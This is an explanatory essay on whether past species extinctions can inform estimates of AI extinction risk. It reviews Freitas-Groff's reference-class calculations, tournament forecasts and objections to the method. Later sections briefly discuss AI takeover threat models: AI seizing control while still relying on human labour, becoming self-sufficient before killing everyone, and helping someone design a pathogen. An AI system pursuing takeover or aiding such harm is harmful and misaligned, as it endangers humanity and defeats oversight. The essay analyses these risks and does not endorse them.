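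Another possibility is that earlier hominins had already killed off Africa's most vulnerable species. Before modern humans spread out of Africa, African mammals were on average about half the size of those on other continents, although larger landmasses usually support larger mammals. Sandom and colleagues also mention that disease may have kept human numbers lower in Africa.

Africa may have lost few species because its animals adapted, which would show that existing species can learn to live with a dangerous newcomer if it improves slowly enough. But if the vulnerable species had already died out, Africa's low losses are only weak evidence of adaptation.

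### Did larger brains help?

*Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer et al., 2022) compared the brain sizes of 50 extinct mammal species with those of 291 living ones. The living species had brains about 53% larger on average, after adjusting for body size and taxonomic order. The researchers suggest that animals with larger brains could adapt their behaviour more easily when conditions changed.

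This is surprising, because large-brained animals tend to breed slowly, which should have made extinction more likely. But it is a correlation, and the 50 extinct species include only those with skulls good enough to measure. There are also big exceptions, such as elephants, which have the largest brains of any land animal. By Andermann and colleagues' count, 15 of the 17 species of elephants and their relatives have died out in the past 126,000 years.

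Neanderthals are a still clearer exception. Their brains were as large as ours.

### The other humans

Several other hominins, all now extinct, were alive when *Homo sapiens* spread through Eurasia. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia, their relatives the Denisovans lived further east, and two small species lived on the islands of Flores and Luzon. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within a few thousand years of modern humans settling in Europe.

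Competition could have driven Neanderthals extinct without any fighting. Suppose they and modern humans relied on the same food, and modern humans left 5% more surviving children per generation. After 5,000 years, or about 200 generations, the ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals would be about 17,000 times its starting value. An advantage that small would be very hard to detect from bones and tools.

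But Neanderthals may already have been at risk of extinction. They lived in small, scattered groups, and Krist Vaesen and co-authors found in a 2019 simulation that inbreeding, difficulty in finding mates and bad luck might have been enough to wipe them out. Others blame sudden cold periods. Neanderthals had already survived hundreds of thousands of years of small numbers and harsh climates, though, so it would be quite a coincidence if these killed them off just as modern humans arrived.

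Merging with modern humans probably explains part of the Neanderthals' disappearance. The two groups had children together, and most people outside Africa get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, so some Neanderthals joined the modern human population and left descendants. If merging were the whole explanation, Neanderthals would have made up only about 2% of the combined population, or somewhat more if natural selection later removed some of their DNA.

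There is less evidence elsewhere. Julien Louys and Patrick Roberts argued in 2020 that the spread of rainforest harmed large mammals and hominins in Southeast Asia. The last known *Homo erectus* fossils from Java are more than 100,000 years old, which is probably too early for *Homo sapiens* to have caused the extinction.

Hominins look like the closest match for humans facing a more capable rival, but there are only a handful of cases, and the newcomer in all of them is Homo sapiens. Still, no other hominin species survived anywhere, which is some evidence that a more capable rival is dangerous, since earlier hominin species had often lived at the same time for hundreds of thousands of years.

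### Rats, dingoes and island birds

A newcomer can cause extinctions without being clever. As people settled the remote Pacific islands over the past 3,500 years, they brought rats, which eat eggs and chicks. About 1,000 bird species died out after people arrived, according to an estimate in *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?*. The same review reports that introduced species have contributed to a third of documented animal extinctions and a quarter of plant extinctions.

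The danger from a new species depends on whether it can do something that existing species have no defence against. Rats aren't generally more capable than birds, but they are dangerous to birds that nest on the ground and have never had to deal with a mammal, especially on islands, where the birds have nowhere else to go.

The dingo, a dog that people brought to Australia several thousand years ago, may be another example. Three animals disappeared from the Australian mainland around the time it arrived: the thylacine (a striped marsupial predator), the Tasmanian devil and a flightless bird, the native-hen. All three survived in Tasmania, which dingoes never reached. Tasmania is therefore almost a control for the dingo's effect, although the mainland's human population may also have been growing at about that time.

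### Is this a sixth mass extinction?

Humans and the species they have introduced to new places have caused so many extinctions that many scientists speak of a sixth mass extinction. Hatfield and colleagues compared the losses of the past 130,000 years with earlier extinction events. About 11% of mammal genera and 12% of bird species have died out in that time, whereas the end-Cretaceous extinction killed an estimated 40% of genera and 76% of species. They conclude that the recent losses are far smaller than the end-Cretaceous ones but probably exceed those of most events since. The main possible exception is a long period of cooling and extinction about 34 million years ago.

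The current rate is more alarming than the total, though the estimated increase depends on the starting rate. Andermann and colleagues find that mammals are now dying out about 1,700 times as fast as they were 126,000 years ago. But the starting rate in that study is 0.04 E/MSY, a tenth of the lower estimate from fossil species. The fossil estimates are 0.4 to 1.8 E/MSY, and the current rate of about 62 E/MSY is 34 to 155 times as high.

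The dispute over the label is mostly about the future. Barnosky and co-authors calculated in 2011 how long it would take to lose 75% of land mammals, birds and amphibians, a common threshold for a mass extinction. If every threatened species died out within a century and losses then continued at the same pace, it would take about 240 to 540 years. If only the critically endangered species died out, over 500 years, and losses continued at that pace, it would take 4,450 to 11,330 years.

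The biologists John Wiens and Kristen Saban objected in 2025 that such high rates could continue only if new threats appeared after today's threatened species had gone. Robert Cowie and co-authors replied that denying that a mass extinction may have begun makes one more likely. Hatfield and colleagues report that no projection based on known threats reaches 75%. On present evidence, calling this a mass extinction is a forecast.

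Future palaeontologists might not notice most of today's extinctions. Nearly 30% of land vertebrate species, including many island species, live where few fossils form, and Hatfield and colleagues cite an estimate that the fossil record would understate current extinctions by 66% to 98%. The record of earlier times presumably has the same gap, so we would probably never know if the ancestors of today's rats wiped out birds on some island ten million years ago.

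### Oxygen and burrowing

Much earlier, cyanobacteria may have killed other organisms by changing the environment. They were the first organisms to release oxygen by photosynthesis, and that oxygen built up in the air about 2.4 billion years ago. Oxygen is poisonous to many microbes that evolved without it, so people often describe this as the first mass extinction. It may have been one, but microbes from that time left too few identifiable fossils for anyone to count the species lost. Many microbes that can't tolerate oxygen still live in mud and in animals' guts.

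Before about 540 million years ago, microbial mats covered much of the seafloor, and soft-bodied organisms lived on them. These organisms disappeared from the fossil record after animals began to graze on the mats and burrow through them. Some palaeontologists think the burrowing animals caused the disappearance, while others think a loss of oxygen or other changes in seawater did.

The mats also helped preserve soft bodies as fossils. By destroying the mats, burrowing animals may have ended the fossil record of these organisms before the organisms died out. *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?* cites these extinctions as an example of how hard it can be to tell a real loss from a gap in the evidence.

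Neither example helps much in estimating how often a newcomer causes extinctions. But they do show that a newcomer could endanger other species without eating them or competing with them for food, for example through its waste, which for cyanobacteria was oxygen.

### Most newcomers do little harm

All these cases are on record because something died out, or seemed to. A fair sample would also include the newcomers that nobody remembers.

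IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, reported in 2023 that people have established more than 37,000 species outside their native ranges. About 3,500 of these have documented harmful effects, and 218 (about 0.6% of the total) have caused the local extinction of a native species. Some of the rest may still cause extinctions, since many arrived recently and a species can take centuries to die out.

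When the number of species stays about level, about one dies out for each new one that evolves. So even if new species had caused every extinction in the fossil record, each would have caused only about one on average. The real average must be lower, because changes in climate, eruptions and asteroids caused many of those extinctions.

This average could hide a few very destructive species among many harmless ones. *Homo sapiens* has probably contributed to the extinction of hundreds of mammal species and more than a thousand bird species. Cats and rats, which people carried around the world, have contributed to several dozen extinctions each. But most new species differ only slightly from the ones they evolved from, so the species around them have usually encountered something very similar before.

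## What numbers for AI risk have been drawn from species extinctions?

In 2023, Freitas-Groff apparently became the first to systematically use species extinctions to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. The estimate for the first fifty years after a superhuman AI arrives was 6.7% with one kind of average and 0.5% with another. Even the lower figure is about 100 times the natural risk over fifty years at 1 E/MSY. But both figures depend more on a few choices in the calculation than on how many animal species died out.

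Steinhardt used extinctions to learn what kinds of things cause catastrophes, but took the probabilities from human history. Most other published forecasts come from asking people for their estimates, which differ at least as much as Freitas-Groff's averages.

### From lost mammals to a probability

Freitas-Groff compares the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most tasks, to the arrival of a much more intelligent species. Humans take the place of the animals that were already there. The calculation has four steps:

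1. **Count the losses.** About half of all megafauna species (large land animals) died out after humans arrived, so a species picked at random had a 50% chance of dying out.
2. **Allow for other intelligent species.** Humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused. The average great ape therefore wiped out 50%/8, or 6.25%, of megafauna species. There are about 450 species of primate, so the average primate wiped out 50%/450, or 0.11%.
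3. **Adjust for speed.** Humans took thousands of years to cause these extinctions, and an AI might act much faster.
4. **Average** the results of several such calculations.

The other calculations start from different losses. Those for genera divide by the four living genera of great apes or the 72 of primates.

| Starting figure | Humans alone | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
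| Megafauna species lost | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species lost | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| Megafauna genera lost | 67% | 17% | 0.9% |
| Mammal species projected to die out within 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

Freitas-Groff also includes mammals that people brought to islands, because these mammals had abilities the local animals had never faced. Each introduced predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, and introduced plant-eaters had no effect.

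The speed adjustment combines two assumptions. The first is that an AI changes the world no faster than humans did. It would then cause almost no extinctions in its first fifty years, so the estimates based on humans become zero. The second is that the effect depends on how much computing the newcomer has done. Freitas-Groff estimated how many computations all human brains had performed by the time of the megafauna extinctions, and used a forecast of computing power to estimate when AI would match that total. The resulting probability was 25% within ten years of superhuman AI and 100% within fifty, so under this assumption the original fifty-year estimates do not change.

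Freitas-Groff describes giving the two assumptions equal weight, which would roughly halve the 8.9% average for an AI's whole lifetime, to about 4.5%. The published fifty-year average is 6.7%, so the calculation seems to favour the faster assumption. The document also reports the same two averages as 6.7% and 0.5% in one place and 8.2% and 0.9% in another. Freitas-Groff warns that the work is rough, and these differences are small compared with the effect of the main choices.

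### Eight apes or 450 primates?

The number of other species to divide by matters most:

| Choice | Range of results | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Which losses to count | 16% to 67% | 4 |
| How many intelligent species to divide by | 0.11% to 50% | 450 |
| Ten years or fifty | 1.6% to 6.7% | 4 |
| Which kind of average to use | 0.5% to 6.7% | 13 |

Dividing by eight means assuming a one-in-eight chance that a superhuman AI would affect people the way humans affected megafauna, and a seven-in-eight chance that it would be as harmless as a gorilla. Dividing by 450 lowers the first chance to one in 450. This is hard to defend because most primates are small monkeys that have never changed their surroundings much, while the AI is assumed to be better than humans at almost everything.

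The argument for dividing at all is that intelligence doesn't always make a species dangerous. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's point that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Humans may be an exception if they are the only intelligent species to have caused extinctions on this scale. But Freitas-Groff acknowledges that humans are also the most intelligent species, so a still more intelligent AI might be even more dangerous.

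The count of great apes is somewhat arbitrary too, because it includes only living species. Adding 20 extinct hominins, for example, would reduce the 6.25% to 1.8%. That assumes all 20 were harmless, though, and some may have helped to kill off large animals in Africa.

To choose between one, eight and 450, a forecaster has to judge how much a superhuman AI would resemble humans rather than other primates. Counting apes more carefully wouldn't solve this problem, because the answer can't be determined from fossils or a list of living species.

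### Two ways to average

To calculate the geometric mean of n estimates, Freitas-Groff converts each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back to a probability. For the three megafauna figures of 50%, 6.25% and 0.11%, the geometric mean is 4.0%, while the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) is 18.8%.

High estimates dominate an arithmetic mean. The 17 species-based estimates for an AI's whole lifetime have an arithmetic mean of 11.9%, and 82% of that comes from the four figures for humans alone. Very low estimates can have a large effect on a geometric mean. For example, dividing the 50% by roughly 6,000 mammal species would give another estimate of 0.008%. Adding it to the megafauna figures would lower their arithmetic mean from 18.8% to 14.1% and their geometric mean from 4.0% to 0.9%.

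The arithmetic mean makes more sense here. If a forecaster gives each of the three figures a one-in-three chance of being right, the overall probability is their arithmetic mean. A geometric mean can be useful for combining several people's estimates of the same thing, because it stops one very high guess from dominating. But these figures reflect different beliefs about what AI is like, and adding an implausible one shouldn't cut the answer by three quarters.

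A single estimate of zero would make the whole geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces each zero with the smallest nonzero estimate. The species-based geometric mean of 0.5% therefore depends partly on that smallest estimate.

### Adding other reference classes

Freitas-Groff combined the species estimates with several other reference classes, giving species the most weight and known extinction threats the next most. All the figures below are for fifty years.

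| Reference class | Extinction, arithmetic mean | Extinction, geometric mean | Share of resources controlled, arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent species | 6.7% | 0.5% | 6.0% |
| Known extinction threats | 0.005% | 0.0004% | None |
| Past inventions | 3.9% | 2.8% | 13.7% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0.14% | 30.5% |
| Product defects | 2.3% | 0.06% | None |
| Governments and companies | None | None | 20% |
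| All classes, weighted | 3.8% | 0.03% | 15.7% |

The overall estimate for extinction is 0.03% or about 4%, depending on which type of average is used. Freitas-Groff considers anything from one in 10,000 to one in six consistent with some reasonable way of choosing and combining the classes. That range includes most published forecasts.

Some of these classes provide very little evidence. For AI systems so far, Freitas-Groff fitted several statistical distributions to the numbers of deaths in a database of incidents and extrapolated them to eight billion deaths. At most a few dozen of the incidents were deadly, and none of the distributions passed a test of fit. The class of product defects includes recalls of cars, drugs and meat. A car with faulty brakes can kill its driver, but it's hard to say what kind of defect would correspond to an AI that kills everyone.

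Freitas-Groff presents the fifty-year figures as the risk by 2070. But the fifty years begin when superhuman AI arrives, so this is right only if such an AI arrived around the time of writing. Otherwise, a forecaster has to multiply the figures by the chance that it arrives before 2070. If that chance were 50%, for example, the 4% would become at most 2%.

### Why control looks likelier than extinction

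In the same exercise, AI's average share of humanity's resources over fifty years was 16% by arithmetic mean and 26% by geometric mean. Freitas-Groff was surprised that this share was much larger than the estimated chance of AI causing extinction.

The species data don't explain this gap. Humans use about half of the world's land, and tracked wildlife populations have shrunk by an average of 69% since 1970. After the same division by apes and primates, these and similar measures give an average share of 6.0%, slightly below the 6.7% for extinction.

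The gap comes from the other classes. Governments and companies already control much of the world's wealth, and Freitas-Groff counts them as a kind of superhuman intelligence because they combine many minds. Forecasts of automation suggest that AI could do a large share of today's work within decades. Several past inventions have also transformed the world, but none has caused human extinction, so transformation has the higher historical frequency.

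These figures measure how much AI might control, which isn't the same as human disempowerment. AI that did half of the world's work would count as controlling a large share of the economy even if it worked for human owners who could switch it off. Freitas-Groff notes that takeover in this broad sense could even increase humanity's potential. Freitas-Groff thinks the combined risk of extinction and permanent disempowerment should fall between the estimates for extinction and those for control.

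### Learning from causes instead of counts

Extinctions can also inform estimates of AI risk without supplying a probability. Freitas-Groff notes that megafauna losses were much heavier in Australia and the Americas, where humans arrived suddenly, than in Africa and Eurasia. This suggests that a sudden jump in AI capabilities would be more dangerous than gradual progress, whatever the overall risk.

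*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* relies on this kind of reasoning. Steinhardt listed the causes of past extinctions alongside the causes of the worst events in human history, and most of them fell into three groups:

- natural events that affect a whole region or the whole world, such as changes in climate
- organisms that copy themselves and that their victims haven't adapted to, such as new diseases and invasive species
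- groups of people who coordinate to gain land, resources or power

Steinhardt argues that anything that causes worldwide damage must either start on that scale or have a way to reach it. A volcano can darken the sky over a continent at once, while a virus has to multiply and an army has to organise. AI can copy itself onto more computers, and developers could train it to coordinate in far larger groups than the groups of about 150 that humans evolved to live in.

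Both kinds of disaster also tend to have several causes. The Black Death struck a Europe already weakened by famine, and many species died out after both hunting and changes in their habitat. Steinhardt therefore also counts indirect effects of AI. For example, AI could put many people out of work and cause political unrest, but it could also make people richer or help prevent famines.

None of this evidence from species extinctions produces a number for AI risk. Steinhardt bases his 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years on wars, famines and epidemics, and adds 10 percentage points for AI by judgment. Together, these figures imply that AI would roughly triple the yearly rate of such catastrophes.

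The historical part of this forecast is uncertain too. A rate of 0.2% a year implies only about one catastrophe of that size since 1500, so the rate depends heavily on how Steinhardt extrapolated from smaller ones. Still, someone who accepts the historical estimate but doubts that AI resembles an invasive species can keep the 5% and replace the 10 points with their own figure. Freitas-Groff's estimates are harder to adjust this way, because the choice of what to divide by already depends on a judgment about AI.

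### What forecasters predicted when asked

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast the risk from AI as well as the total risk described earlier. Hadshar gives the median forecasts of the superforecasters and the AI experts. A fall in the world's population to below 5,000 counted as extinction, and the death of more than 10% of people within five years counted as a catastrophe.

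| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Steinhardt's 10 percentage points for AI over 25 years is about twice the experts' forecast of catastrophe by 2050 and 14 times the superforecasters'.

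Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither of the two groups changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, even though the organisers rewarded good arguments.

The organisers couldn't directly reward accuracy about 2100, so they rewarded forecasters for predicting what the other participants would say. Hadshar reports that the people who did this best gave lower estimates of AI extinction risk, 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts. This is fairly weak evidence for the lower figures, because that top fifth of experts was only five people, and the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, which is easier in a small group whose members often discuss forecasts.

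More recent forecasts are no closer to agreement. The 5% median in the survey that Kauk analysed also covers disempowerment, so it isn't directly comparable with the tournament's 3%. The Anthropic researcher's figure of more than 10% within a decade was a personal estimate.

### How the forecasters used base rates

Tournament participants worked in teams and wrote down their reasons, which relied heavily on base rates for some risks. For pandemics, many teams started from how often a disease had killed more than 1% of people in the past. They commonly used about 0.3% a year, or a little over 20% by 2100, and then adjusted that rate for modern medicine, travel and laboratories.

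The teams had no comparable starting point for AI. One team thought AI was very unlikely to kill almost everyone even on "the most expansive interpretation of the base rate". Other teams applied base rates to AI progress instead. Because earlier predictions of human-level AI had been wrong, they concluded that current predictions were probably too optimistic as well.

Much of the argument in Hadshar's summary was about how hard it would be to kill everyone. About two million people live in the Sahara, and thousands of others live in groups that avoid outside contact. One team compared these people to raccoons, which humans have never tried to exterminate because raccoons aren't a threat.

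The species record supports only part of this argument. Humans have left many small, adaptable animals alone. But many of the species that died out weren't a threat to humans either, and some disappeared because people had destroyed their food or habitat. Forecasters who gave higher estimates had this kind of extinction in mind when they suggested an AI might use up resources people need or cool the planet to suit its machines.

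### Tournament forecasts and fossil rates

The superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk from natural hazards are close to those from fossils. Hadshar gives their median forecast of human extinction by 2100 from causes unrelated to humans as 0.0043%. Fossil estimates for mammals of 0.4 to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years imply a risk of 0.003% to 0.014% over the same 78 years. The superforecasters' forecast for AI was 0.38%, almost 90 times their forecast for natural causes.

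Participants in the tournament also predicted the year in which humans would go extinct. According to Williams, the superforecasters' median answer was the year 15,000 and the experts' was 6261. If the risk were constant, these dates would imply rates of about 50 and 160 E/MSY. At 1 E/MSY, humans would have an even chance of still existing in about 690,000 years.

Forecasters were very unsure about these dates, and the superforecasters' range ran from 2250 to about the year 1.6 million. They disagreed about whether technology would remain dangerous or humanity would be much safer after surviving a short risky period. Some used the Doomsday Argument to calculate how many people are still to be born. Like Gott's rule, it starts from the assumption that we are not at a special point in human history.

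In a survey run alongside the tournament, college graduates gave a median extinction date of 2500. They also predicted nine billion more births, which would take only 70 years at the current rate of about 130 million a year. Nobody asked them for reasons, so it's hard to know how seriously they meant either answer.

### Who was right about AI progress?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares forecasts with outcomes on 38 of the tournament's short-term questions, including four about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI's progress. On average, experts had given a 24.6% chance to the results that AI achieved, and superforecasters had given 9.7%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in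 July 2025, which experts had thought 8.6% likely and superforecasters 2.3%.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds the same pattern in the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts for the end of 2026 were better than most but also underestimated progress.

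Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's predictions for 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, was close: 40%, compared with an actual score of 40.7%. Forecasters were about 13 percentage points too low on a test of simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on a test of cybersecurity.

It's tempting to conclude that the experts were also right about extinction, since they were closer on AI progress. But a forecast of extinction from AI by a certain date combines two judgments:

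chance that advanced AI arrives in time × chance that it causes extinction if it does

The test results are mainly evidence about the first. In a follow-up survey, the tournament's organisers asked participants to assume that AGI, defined here as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world as much, had arrived by 2070. Hadshar compares the answers with what the same people had said without that assumption:

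| Risk of human extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

If faster progress convinced everyone that AGI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' estimate for 2100 should rise about fourfold, but the experts' would still be six times as high. So most of their disagreement about this century is about what AGI would do. The gap is much smaller for 2200, so part of the disagreement is about how soon extinction might follow AGI. These comparisons are approximate because the follow-up question didn't specify AI as the cause.

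The follow-up answers are also the fairest to compare with Freitas-Groff's estimates, which assume that superhuman AI exists. The superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6% are close to the two species-based averages of 0.5% and 6.7%. This is probably a coincidence, since a different denominator would have changed those averages a lot.

Fast progress could still affect the second judgment. If AGI arrives in 2030 instead of 2065, people will have had less time to learn how to control it, so the chance that it causes extinction may be higher. Someone who expected slow progress because they generally assume little will change might underestimate the chance of extinction for the same reason.

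The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no link between how well tournament participants did on short-term questions and how worried they were about extinction. However, this measure of accuracy covered every subject in the tournament, so it could miss a link specific to AI.

Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts had also expected more progress in clean energy than the superforecasters did, and there the superforecasters were closer. For example, experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50.

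Waiting until 2100 won't settle which forecast was better. If humans are extinct, nobody will be left to compare them. If humans are still here, a forecaster who gave a 0.38% chance of extinction will have assigned 99.62% to what happened, and one who gave 3% will have assigned 97%, which favours the lower forecast by odds of only about 1.03 to 1.

Forecasters therefore need earlier events on which the two sides disagree. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and came up with 75 questions intended to have answers that would change their estimates of AI risk. The next tournament questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

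## Where does the comparison between extinct species and humanity break down?

Forecasts of extinction risk from AI differ partly because forecasters use different comparisons. Some critics think forecasters shouldn't use extinct species as one of them. They are right that we can't learn from past extinctions whether anyone will build an AI beyond human control. Their objection is weaker if the question is what would happen to people if someone did build one.

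### One event, several frequencies

As the philosopher Alan Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), we can classify the same event in various ways, and its probability can change depending on how we classify it. This is the reference class problem. For example, the arrival of an AI more capable than people could belong to any of these classes:

| Reference class | What happened |
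|---|---|
| Inventions that people might have feared | None caused human extinction |
| Species established outside their native range | 0.6% caused the local extinction of a native species |
| Humans meeting large mammals in sub-Saharan Africa | 5% of the mammal species died out |
| Humans meeting large mammals worldwide | 34% died out |
| Humans meeting large mammals in Australasia | 68% died out |
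| *Homo sapiens* meeting other hominins | All the others died out |

Even if every count in the table were exactly right, a forecaster would still have to choose which one to use, because a frequency describes the members of a class and gives no information about whether a new case belongs to it.

A common rule for choosing a reference class, which goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. The rule often fails to pick out a single class. Humans are both hominins and widespread mammals, and these groups probably have different extinction rates. The narrower class of widespread hominins contains only a species or two, such as *Homo erectus*, which is too few for useful statistics.

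An insurer can at least test its choice of reference class. If it groups a million drivers by age and every group has the same number of accidents, it can try a different grouping. Human extinction is an individual case, and *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistics alone can't solve the reference class problem for individual cases, although making many predictions at once helps to reduce it.

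People usually see the reference class problem as a difficulty for the view that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek argues that rival views face versions of it too, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. A forecaster who says 5% from judgment alone still faces the choice of a reference class.

### "An event like no other"

Narayanan and Kapoor reject animal extinctions as a reference class for AI. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a reference class is useful only as far as the process behind the past events resembles the one behind the new event. The resemblance is very close for coin tosses, good enough for car accidents, where estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data, and looser for political events such as a country leaving the euro. They call human extinction from AI "an event like no other",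 though they accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree.

Their main objection is that the extinction of animals like the mammoth has no bearing on the biggest unknowns, which are whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) and whether people would lose control of it.

This is convincing, but the forecast has another part:

chance that people build such an AI × chance that they lose control of it × chance that this ends in extinction

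Extinctions after humans arrived are weak evidence about the last part. Suppose a forecaster uses them to put it anywhere from 5% to 68%, the range across regions for large mammals. If the first two parts multiply to anything from 0.1% to 50%, the overall risk is between 0.005% and 34%. Even if fossils could show that the last part is exactly 34%, the overall risk would still be anywhere from 0.034% to 17%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the first two parts, which fossils can't help estimate.

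Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with policy. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people an explanation, and that a guess expressed as a number doesn't provide one. They don't object to forecasting as an academic activity, and they accept that past catastrophes can offer qualitative insights.

### Hidden starting points

A forecaster who throws out every reference class still needs some basis for a probability. According to Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. Most people find that absurd because they know that most technologies haven't destroyed the world, so they are already using past technologies as a reference class. But AI is probably more dangerous than many past technologies, so counting them isn't enough to determine the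 probability.

The 50% estimate has its own reference class problem, because it depends on dividing the future into two outcomes, destruction and survival. If we divide it into destruction, great prosperity and little change, knowing nothing would seem to imply a one-in-three chance of destruction. The argument still works against anyone who rejects all reference classes and then calls the risk tiny.

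Survey answers can depend heavily on an unstated starting point. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a survey in which college graduates gave a median 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, researchers first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower, although the examples contained no information about AI. If a forecaster names a reference class, other people can at least see the starting point and object to it.

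According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a "normal" technology like electricity, and think utopian and dystopian predictions both tend to treat it as something like a separate species. Electricity is also a reference class, but it contains no extinctions. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* disputes their inference that AI is continuous with past technologies because its effects arrive gradually. The loss of large mammals in North America supports this objection, because it probably took thousands of years, which suggests that gradual effects can still be severe.

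A reader of the newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that if nobody can estimate the risk from AI, nobody can be confident that restricting AI would increase it.

### Reference class tennis

Forecasters take the "outside view" when they predict from similar past cases and the "inside view" when they predict from the details of the case at hand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, objects when people invoke the outside view as a reason to stop arguing.

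Yudkowsky (2010) accepts in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* that it is sometimes sensible to end an argument by appealing to similar past cases. Japanese students who expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline finished one day before it, just as they had with earlier work. If one of them promises to finish the next essay early, the past essays are a better guide than the plan, because much the same process produced them all and the next essay resembles them as closely as they resemble one another.

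There is no set of similar past cases from which to predict the effects of AI that improves itself. One commenter compared predictions of it to other beliefs that a new world was coming, which had supposedly always been wrong. The economist Robin Hanson compared it to four earlier jumps in growth, the latest being industry, and extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky would compare it to the origin of life, which suggests that expecting things to go on much as before would be a serious mistake. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that their comparison was the right one. Yudkowsky calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis".

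Hanson replied in the comments that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's case at length, so it was unfair to describe him as ending the argument. Freitas-Groff likewise thinks a reference class should start a conversation, not end it. He responds to the charge of "reference class tennis" that some classes are more plausible than others, and that listing them shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate. For example, people who rely more on what humans did to other animals should be more worried about AI.

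That answers the complaint about ending debate well, but the starting point still affects the final estimate. Suppose two people agree that the special features of AI triple the odds of extinction. One starts from the 34% of large mammals that died out and arrives at 61%. The other starts from the 0.6% of introduced species that caused a local extinction and arrives at 1.8%. Their estimates are far apart even though they agree on every argument about AI, so they also need to argue about how well each reference class fits.

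### People build AI, and AI needs people

Ground sloths had no influence over what kind of hunters humans became, but people choose what to train AI systems to do, and they can test a system and decide not to release it. How much this lowers the estimated risk of losing control of AI depends on how well training and testing work.

However, the fact that people design technologies raises the estimated risk from misuse. Sienicki and Sienicki note that misuse may begin with a system that works exactly as intended. Rats drove some island birds to extinction, but nobody had bred them as a weapon for that purpose.

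AI also depends on people more than human hunters depended on any one kind of prey. It needs people to make its chips, run its power stations and mines, and carry out repairs. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself after every human had died. Today's AI clearly couldn't. Cotra argues that AI would have to reach this point before killing everyone, or it would destroy itself as well. For now, this dependence lowers the chance that an AI would deliberately cause human extinction.

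An AI system that depended on people but disregarded its own survival could still help to kill everyone, for example by designing a pathogen for someone who wanted one. Cotra also thinks AI could take over the world while it still relied on people for physical work. Dependence therefore protects better against extinction than against disempowerment.

AI's dependence on humans may not last. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon it will end. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. He argues that robots have nothing as good as a human hand, need frequent repairs and would lack the unwritten knowledge of people who run chip factories. Cotra thinks the main obstacle is the robots' software, which is improving.

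In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. At that rate, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten years. But this growth begins only after full automation, which Lee expects to take decades.

### Foresight and self-made threats

Unlike any animal in the fossil record, people can foresee a new competitor and agree with their neighbours to keep it out, which lowers the risk estimate if they actually do it. Agreement is difficult when each company or country gains by moving first. This race has no parallel in the extinction of the moa, which played no part in bringing humans to New Zealand.

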